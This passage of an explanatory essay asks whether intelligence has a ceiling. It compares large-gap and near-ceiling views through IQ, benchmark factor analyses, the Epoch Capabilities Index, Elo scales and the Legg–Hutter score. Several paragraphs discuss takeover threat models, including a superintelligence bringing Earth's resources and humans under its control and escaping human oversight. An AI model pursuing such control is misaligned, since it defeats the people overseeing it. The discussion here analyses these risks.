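# Whether intelligence has a ceiling, and what flight and other engineering comparisons show about superhuman AI

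## What a ceiling and a gap would mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Computers already outdo everyone at arithmetic and chess, but the dispute is about whether a machine could outdo the best people across a wide range of work, including science and negotiation, and by how much. People who expect a large gap often point to flight, since aircraft now fly much faster than any bird. Others expect a small one. They doubt that thinking works like flying, and think a trained person with good tools may already do most mental work about as well as anything could.

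The *large-gap claim* is that AI can exceed the best humans by a very wide margin across most intellectual work. The opposing *near-ceiling claim* is that human intelligence is already close to the best possible, so further gains in it would be marginal. A *ceiling* is a level of some stated measure that no system can exceed, whether because of logic, physics or the nature of the task. *Headroom* is the distance between human performance and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful adult never loses and no amount of computing power can improve on that. Chess turned out to have plenty of headroom above the best grandmasters. Much of the disagreement is over whether medicine or politics is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess.

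Both claims could be false. People could be far below the ceiling and still have no rival if engineers never find a way to build anything more intelligent.

### Four propositions

Arguments about superhuman AI often run four propositions together:

1. A single scale can rank every mind, human or machine, by its intelligence.
2. That scale has no limit near the human level.
3. Engineers can build machines that climb far up it.
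4. A high place on it brings power over the world.

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized a similar set of claims. He argued that the fear of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions, none supported by evidence, including that intelligence can grow without limit and that enough of it would solve most of our problems. His objection to measuring intelligence on a single scale is a good one. Nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns. But the takeover scenario needs fewer of these assumptions than Kelly supposed.

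Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, accept that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Their page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "no". (A scalar is a quantity that one number describes, such as height.) They also grant that more computing hardware may not always make a smarter machine, and that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into power. But they deny that such complications would happen to stop AI close to the human range. They add that human intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet it put humans far beyond chimpanzees.

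The economist Noah Smith doubts that there is much room above human intelligence, but still expects AI to transform production. Writing on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, Smith allowed that people may already be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as drawing patterns from sparse data and forming judgements. Smith expects the transformation because a firm can build more data centres and run more copies, and because computers can hold and search more data than any person or committee could.

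One can also consistently accept the first three propositions and reject the fourth. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supported the fourth on the grounds that humanity owes its dominance to its brains and that brain power is arguably the main thing that sets the pace of civilisation. Against this, Kelly points in his essay in The Technium to research on ageing and cancer, where somebody has to run experiments on living tissue and wait for the results, however brilliant the person or machine reading them. One can therefore believe in a machine far cleverer than any biologist and still expect its experiments on ageing in mice to take years.

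Kaj Sotala's paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) distinguishes how much more capable AI could become from how easily it could get there. The claim that a large gap could open between AI and humans requires both that much greater capability is possible and that AI can reach it, at least given enough time. The claim doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since a machine could be far ahead of humans on many separate measures. It also doesn't settle how much power such a machine would have.

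### How high the bar stands

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom (2014) quotes this passage in *Superintelligence* and sets a similar bar, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" matters because Good's definition, read literally, rules out every possible machine, since nothing can far surpass a careful adult at noughts and crosses. Good also compares the machine with one person at a time, while Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the machine must outperform teams as well.

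*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a machine at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. "ASI", artificial superintelligence, must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human activity. The report proposes comparing the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. To pass, the machine must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, it would have about a year to outdo 200,000 person-years of work, or about 5,000 forty-year careers.

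The human standard is tied to a date because better tools make people more capable, so the standard would otherwise rise as technology improves. At the extreme, a group with enough time could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter standard, under which a system counts as ASI only when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They rejected it, partly because people would still have to steer such a system towards results they found worthwhile.

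Good's bar and the DeepMind test set very different standards. A machine that outdid the leading specialist in every field as clearly as that specialist outdoes a good student would easily clear Good's bar. It might still fail the DeepMind test, because one genius, even of that order, would not obviously replace an entire research field for a decade. A million copies of a competent expert, running fast and sharing everything they learn, might pass the DeepMind test even if no copy thinks better than a person does, because Genewein and colleagues allow a collective of millions of instances to count as a single system.

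That possibility means the two claims are not simple opposites. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary, sets out the three ways Bostrom's book says an intellect can be super. It can do what people do but faster, combine many smaller intellects, or manage intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Grace compares this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The near-ceiling claim is about quality, the equivalent of better cakes. Someone who accepts it can still expect machines to far exceed us in total output, which is more or less Smith's position. Whether that counts as a concession to the large-gap claim depends on what one chooses to measure.

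Some people use the word "superintelligence" much more loosely. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Smith's Noahpinion post, announced that superintelligence had already arrived, reasoning that after an hour's conversation, a current model seems smarter than a person's ten smartest friends. Sosin and the DeepMind team could agree on every fact about that model and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

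### Slowing down, stopping and pulling ahead

People who doubt the large-gap claim often say that intelligence has "diminishing returns", and people who hear them often take this to mean a limit. It is weaker than that. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes $A$ for some measure of a machine's cognitive capability and starts from a standard equation for its growth:

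$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and returns diminish whenever $r$ is below 1. In the harsh case of $r = -1$, every doubling of capability halves the speed of further progress. The solution is $A(t) = \sqrt{A_0^2 + 2kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. Each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, but $A$ still passes every level eventually.

A ceiling needs a different equation. The simplest one subtracts a term that starts small and comes to dominate:

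$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

While $A$ is small, its growth looks exponential. As $A$ approaches $K$, growth slows toward zero, and if $A$ starts below $K$ it never exceeds it. Ord also distinguishes a ceiling from a limit on speed. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, capability might settle into linear or steady exponential growth and never plateau.

The difference matters in practice because the resources going into AI are growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. Suppose each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, which is a severe case of diminishing returns. Machines would still gain a step a year for as long as the growth continued. Diminishing returns to effort therefore affect when machines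 reach a given capability and how much money it costs to get there. The near-ceiling claim needs evidence that the steps run out, or that each one improves the quality of the work less than the one before.

A plateau in AI progress would not be enough by itself to establish the near-ceiling claim either. Ord lists several things that could halt progress well below any limit on intelligence itself, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. If progress stopped next year at about the level of a good professional because the useful data had run out, it would look as if the near-ceiling claim were true, but the plateau would be evidence about data, not about a limit on intelligence.

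Comparisons with flight also make it easy to confuse a threshold with a margin. Whether a machine can fly at all is a threshold, and how much faster it flies than a swift is a margin. The first aeroplane to leave the ground under control crossed the threshold but was still, by most standards, a worse flier than a pigeon. Similarly, a machine that beats the world's best player at a game has crossed a threshold, but the win alone doesn't show whether the machine is slightly better or far beyond human reach. The large-gap claim is about margins, so a list of human records that machines have broken cannot establish it without some account of how far the machines exceeded them.

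Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) distinguishes five levels of machine ability in any one domain: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal (nothing could do better). It defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because people can already play some games, such as noughts and crosses, perfectly, so no machine could do better. It also implies that if people were at the ceiling in every domain, they would count as superintelligent, and so would a machine that merely matched them. Yudkowsky thinks a limit exists but is very far off. He compares it to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still makes a flame-retardant suit useless. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who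 thinks it is enough to prove that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

### Why the answer matters, and who holds which view

Good predicted that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom based the best-known argument for catastrophe on this idea. An argument map of his book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists among the premises that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The large-gap claim, if true, would clearly support that premise. It would also make human oversight difficult,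 because people would be checking plans and forecasts that they could not improve on. If the near-ceiling claim is true, a panel of experts has a real chance of catching a bad plan. A developer a few months ahead would also have less to gain, since its rivals would soon reach the same ceiling. There would still be danger, because a very large number of fast, expert-level machines might be enough to take control, but it would come from their numbers and speed and would call for different precautions.

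Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all hold the large-gap claim. Bostrom pictures AI as a train that rushes through "Humanville Station" without stopping. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least in the case of collectives of AI systems, but they insist that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The AI researcher François Chollet holds the near-ceiling claim most clearly, likening further gains in intelligence to making an already round ball rounder. Kelly asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?", which shifts the burden of proof without quite asserting the claim. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the near-ceiling claim task by task. They accept that AI outdoes people at chess, but predict that it will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting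 events such as elections. Narayanan presented their general outlook in a talk at Harvard, Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), as an alternative to treating AI as a potential superintelligence.

Judging between these camps first requires choosing a measure of intelligence, because a gap can be wide on one measure and invisible on another, and some definitions of intelligence have a built-in maximum. We can then ask how far aircraft outdo birds and what we can infer from that, before turning to technologies such as heat engines and communication codes, whose limits engineers know exactly. The next step is to examine the limits that physics, hardware and the task itself place on thinking. We need those limits to say how far below them people are and how far machines have already surpassed people. The last question is how much power over the world a lead would give, since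 that depends on the size of the lead and the kind of work it covers.

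## Choosing a measure: one number or many

People sometimes predict an AI "a thousand times smarter" than a person. Whether the phrase means anything depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. An *ordinal scale* only ranks things, as finishing places in a race do, and coming first rather than third doesn't mean running three times as fast. On the Celsius scale, a difference of ten degrees is the same anywhere, but zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Multiples such as "twice" or "a thousand times" make sense only on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero, as length and weight do.

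Some measures of a machine's performance have a true zero, including words written per minute, cost per task and number of mistakes. A model can write a thousand times faster than a novelist, and we can check this by timing both. Calling it "a thousand times smarter" would require a ratio scale of intelligence, and IQ, the best-known measure, isn't one.

### Why IQ can't carry the claim

To make an IQ scale, test-makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell curve. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above the average, and about one in 741 scores above 145. A score therefore shows how rare a result is among people, not how much ability a person has. If everyone could suddenly solve twice as many problems, test-makers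 would refit the curve and the average would be 100 again.

An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, and the world's present population is only about a ninth of that. No sample could contain enough such people to check the score. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, which is a rank of one in $N$, where $N$ has more than 94,000 digits. A population that large could never exist, since even the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits.

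A machine that gets every question on an IQ test right has done at least as well as the best people in the sample, but the test can't measure how much better it is. IQ scores also don't support the claim that humans are near the ceiling of intelligence. Scores above 160 are very rare because test-makers fit the results to a bell curve, and they would be just as rare if human ability stopped far short of any limit.

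### The general factor in people

IQ tests work as well as they do because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. Statisticians summarise it with the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This sum estimates the *general factor*, or *g*, and typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Sets of tests that different researchers built independently give general factors that correlate at above 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

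So *g* is a real regularity, but psychologists still dispute what causes it. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests then share about 36 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Across ten such tests, one factor accounts for about 64% of the variation, which is more than in real human data.

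The factor also describes only differences between people, so it leaves out any ability that everyone has equally. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, which puts people far ahead of chimpanzees but adds almost nothing to *g*. A person's score on the factor is a distance from the sample average, as with IQ, so *g* doesn't provide the missing ratio scale either.

### A general factor in machines

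Researchers also test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on many *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Researchers can treat each model like one person taking a set of benchmarks.

The first such studies disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It covered only 29 models, and the largest factor explained 33% of the variation that the tests shared, according to a later review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) instead found a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac asked whether to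 call this factor intelligence or achievement, since a model trained on most of the internet may be showing what it has absorbed rather than how well it can think.

Later work mostly supports a general factor, though its size varies a lot. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure is 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports about half for a much more varied collection. These percentages aren't estimates of the same quantity, since Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and code, while Epoch AI's collection also includes games, video and operating a computer. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that the population of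 models changes from one study to the next, which partly explains why researchers disagree on the number of factors.

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a general factor might just reflect the passage of time. Krakauer checked this by removing the part of each score that the model's release date predicts. The general factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so time accounts for some of it but not most. The check can't rule out other common causes. Companies train their models on much the same text and work towards the same well-known benchmarks, and a company with more money can improve everything at once.

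Krakauer also found hints that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began selling "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

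Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves its performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on this factor are good at operating software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

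The difference matters a lot for the large-gap claim. In the deep world, a machine far ahead in mathematics should soon be far ahead in law and medicine. In the contingent world, it could still get there, but somebody would have to invest in each gain separately.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They wanted to compare models across many years, which no single benchmark allows, since old models score nothing on hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on easy ones. They assumed that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the score depends on the difference:

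$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It scores 73% if its capability is one unit higher, 95% if three units higher, and 99.8% if six units higher.

A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on the easy and medium benchmarks and another on the medium and hard ones, their scores on the medium benchmarks make it possible to place both models on the same scale.

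The fit is fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explains on average 81% of the variation in results. It also predicts a measure from outside those benchmarks, the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that horizon. Ho and colleagues nonetheless state that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative.

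The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore had to fix two points, and chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 for GPT-5, from 2025, though 0 and 20 would have worked as well. Differences between scores are meaningful, at least if the assumed curve is about right, but ratios are not.

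The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, as listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The latest record is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The five-point gain is therefore about four months of progress at the recent rate.

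Even the order of two models can be uncertain. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which attaches probabilities to its estimates, and Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Perfect scores also cause difficulty, because under the formula only a model of infinite capability scores exactly 100%. Researchers therefore have to choose how to treat a model that gets everything right, and Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results.

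The ECI has no maximum, so its steady rise isn't evidence that intelligence has no ceiling. It compares models with one another, not with people. Adding people would be awkward because strong models have failed some tests that almost anyone can pass, so no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both people and models.

### Jagged performance

Researchers call a system *jagged* when it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A calculator is an extreme case. Language models are much less uneven, but they are still jagged, even though their scores across tasks show a strong general factor.

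One leading model can be more capable than another overall but less capable in a particular subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index by subject. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 across subjects. A correlation of 0.73 is high, but it still means that two benchmarks disagree about which model is better in nearly a quarter of all pairs of models, if scores roughly follow bell curves. The correlation can be lower when the tests differ more. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares ARC-AGI,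 a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, with LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The models that did better on the puzzles were not always the ones people preferred.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of "intelligence", starting from a system's expected performance over a range of tasks. They add that an average isn't enough. Two systems can have the same average when one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at some trivial ones, and nobody would trust them with the same job. This approach handles jaggedness sensibly and avoids the argument over whether a hidden quantity lies behind the scores. But somebody still has to choose how much each task counts toward the average.

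### The case against a single ladder

The objection that intelligence has many dimensions is nearly as old as AI research. In 1960 Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, proposed treating intelligence as an $n$-dimensional continuum that includes both people and machines. (He also drew a comparison with flight.) This view replaces the question "can machines think?" with questions about where a machine stands on each dimension and how far it can move. Armer used this to argue for taking machines seriously, since a machine can be far along some dimensions while still behind people on others.

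More recent critics use the same picture against superintelligence. On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, as an example of the complaint that the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as one-dimensional. Kelly goes furthest, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in his essay in The Technium. He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs: "You cannot optimize every dimension." On this view, a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, just as a Swiss army knife cuts wood less well than a saw.

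With a fixed budget of weight or money, improving one feature of a design usually makes another worse. But budgets differ. A modern laptop is faster than a desktop computer from 1985, stores more, weighs less and uses less power, because forty years of better manufacturing relaxed all these limits together. A machine with far more computing power than a brain might similarly be ahead of people on every dimension, even if specialised machines beat it on each.

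Comparing systems dimension by dimension, without a single scale, gives what mathematicians call a *partial ordering*. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. If each is better at something, the ordering doesn't rank them at all. The scores below are invented, with higher being better:

| | Proving theorems | Negotiating | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
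| Human expert | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Machine P | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Machine Q | 55 | 65 | 45 |
| Machine R | 95 | 80 | 90 |

Machine R ranks first whatever weights are chosen. Machine Q is slightly ahead of the expert on all three tasks. Neither Machine P nor the expert is ahead of the other on all three. A plain average puts P ahead, by 63 to 50, but if negotiating counts three times as much as each of the other tasks, the expert leads by 54 to 50. Whether P is "smarter than a person" therefore depends on how much negotiating matters.

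The comparison between R and the expert depends only on their ranking on each task, so it would also hold if someone stretched or squeezed the scores in any column. An average requires the columns to share a unit, and there is no obvious unit for both theorems and negotiations.

Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people. He may be right, but that doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. His stronger claim, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, fails for a machine like R.

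A partial ordering can show that Q and R are both ahead of the expert, but not that R's lead is large and Q's small. Measuring the size of a lead requires a meaningful unit on each task, such as error rate or time taken. The test also becomes harder to pass as the list of tasks grows, because a single exception is enough to fail it. Kelly's acorn example means that people don't rank above squirrels by this standard. Nobody takes that as a serious challenge to human intelligence, which suggests that ordinary comparisons between minds already give some tasks much more weight than others. The large-gap claim concerns most intellectual work, so a few such exceptions don't refute it, but many would, unless its defenders could explain why those tasks count for little.

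### The same progress on different scales

Choosing a single task doesn't settle the matter, because one task can have several natural measures. Ord takes chess as an example. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A is rated $R_A$ and player B is rated $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

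where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Rearranging gives the odds in A's favour, $E_A/(1-E_A) = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$. Every 400 points of rating multiplies the odds by ten, so a rating is really the logarithm of a player's strength.

Now suppose that a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 50 rating points a year:

| Year | Rating lead | Odds in its favour | Expected score |
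|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, doubling about every two and a half years. The expected score shoots up and then flattens out just below 100%. A believer in explosive progress, a believer in steady progress and a believer in a ceiling could each publish one column of this table as a graph and be telling the truth. Ord doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which measure is the natural one. (How ratings behave near perfect play is a further question.)

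Whether AI progress in general looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. The ECI has been rising linearly, at 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that conversion still holds, this rate corresponds to a sevenfold increase in time horizon every year. Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially by any measure. Time horizons have since grown exponentially, which answers the claim as he put it, although someone who prefers a scale like the ECI can still describe the same progress as linear.

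Ord's most striking example is reliability. Engineers often measure how long a machine runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it ever reached 100%, a graph of its average time between failures would shoot up to infinity, while a graph of its success rate would show the same finite improvement as a rise to 100%.

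Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. It might still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

To sort out which differences between measures matter, Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Elo ratings and odds are similar, but time between failures and reliability aren't, because reliability can't exceed 100%. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so taking the logarithm can turn exponential growth into a straight line but can't create or remove a ceiling. Converting a measure to a percentage can create one, and some definitions of intelligence have a maximum for much the same reason.

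### Signs that a claim has changed scales

Arguments about superhuman AI often start on one scale and finish on another. Some of the switches are easy to spot:

- A multiple comes without a unit. "Ten times smarter" might mean ten times as fast, a tenth of the mistakes or odds of ten to one. Any of these could be true, and none implies the others.
- The evidence is about what goes in, and the conclusion is about what comes out. "Computing power will grow tenfold, so AI will be ten times as intelligent" is the obvious case.
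- Somebody calls progress exponential, linear or diminishing without saying what is on the vertical axis. It is worth asking whether the description would survive taking a logarithm.
- A score near 100% stands in for a limit on intelligence. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on a medical exam has gained one point and halved its errors. It may also have run out of exam, in which case a harder one would show whether there was more to gain.
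- A lead on an average becomes a lead at everything. The highest ECI score doesn't make a model the best at software engineering, and it gives no direct comparison with a surgeon.

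## Definitions of intelligence that contain a maximum

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum value. Other definitions of intelligence have one, and anyone who accepts such a definition has to accept that intelligence has a ceiling. But the existence of a ceiling doesn't show how far below it people are. For example, no runner can exceed the speed of light, but knowing that doesn't help us work out whether the best sprinters could run any faster.

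### The Legg–Hutter score

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in 2007. They imagined putting an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, into every environment that a computer could simulate, and averaging how well it does:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score. Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a stock market, with a rule for giving rewards, and $E$ is the set of all these environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

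The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. The weights add up to at most 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so no score can exceed 1.

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. The weights in that score can be treated as the odds in a lottery that picks the agent's environment. Simple environments are more likely, and the agent isn't told which one was picked. The score is then the reward the agent can expect. AIXI takes the lottery's odds as its starting beliefs and updates them after every observation, lowering the probability of environments in which that observation was unlikely. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future, allowing for what it will learn on the way. AIXI therefore maximises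 exactly the quantity that the score measures, so almost by construction, no agent can score higher.

AIXI can still lose in a particular environment. Suppose two equally simple worlds each have two doors, and the agent can open only one. The reward is behind the left door in one world and the right door in the other. AIXI has to guess, and an agent that always makes the opposite guess will beat it in one of the two worlds. Genewein and colleagues add that a more specialised system may also beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's score is a ceiling on the average over all environments, so a person or machine could outperform it on some of the tasks we care about.

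### How fast an ideal learner learns

AIXI makes its predictions by a method called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. The method considers every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the method gives to the digit at step $t$ being a 1, and $q_t$ the true probability. The total squared error then has a limit:

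$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(p_t - q_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The errors over an infinite sequence have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero. If the process that generates the digits takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum never exceeds about 347, however long the sequence runs.

A simpler bound holds when the sequence involves no chance. A predictor that always guesses the digit Solomonoff's method thinks more likely makes at most $K(\mu)$ mistakes. The correct program starts with a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and keeps all of it, because its predictions are always right. Each wrong guess eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the correct program's weight, so it can halve at most $K(\mu)$ times.

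Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient method possible, averaged over all computable environments. Counting mistakes on the same sequences would not compare people with it fairly, because people start with prior knowledge. Anyone who remembers the Fibonacci numbers will recognise them after a few terms, perhaps sooner than an ideal learner that has never seen any mathematics. A fair comparison would have to give the ideal learner everything the person had seen since birth, and also allow for what evolution built into the brain.

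### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding $K(\mu)$ would require running every shorter program and checking whether any simulates the environment. Some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. $K$ is therefore uncomputable, and so are AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of $K$.

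Programmers can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence. No real machine can reach AIXI's score, and the best score a buildable machine could reach may be a good deal lower, so people could be far below AIXI and still close to the best that anyone can build.

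The score also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Theorists often ignore this choice because translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Although nobody would choose it on purpose, the definition allows a language whose shortest program, a single bit long, simulates a world that gives the full reward to an agent that does nothing. That world would have a weight of one half, so the agent would score at least 0.5.

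Even in a sensible language, a score near the maximum might mean very little. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite list of the simplest environments holds almost all of the weight. An agent that mastered those and failed at everything else could get 99% of the maximum score. If running a hospital takes at least 1,000 bits to describe as an environment, its weight is at most $2^{-1000}$, and an agent that went from hopeless to perfect at it would raise its score by less than one part in $10^{300}$.

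A 2017 essay on The Intrinsic Perspective argues that every human would score low, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels on a screen that are exactly the same colour. This may be right, but counting problems isn't enough to show it, because the Legg–Hutter score gives the simplest ones much more weight. The score doesn't really support either the large-gap claim or the near-ceiling claim, because nobody can say what a person's score is or how much a given difference in score matters.

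### Chollet's rounder ball

François Chollet proposed a different definition in 2019. He defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how well a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skill. In simplified form, his formula is

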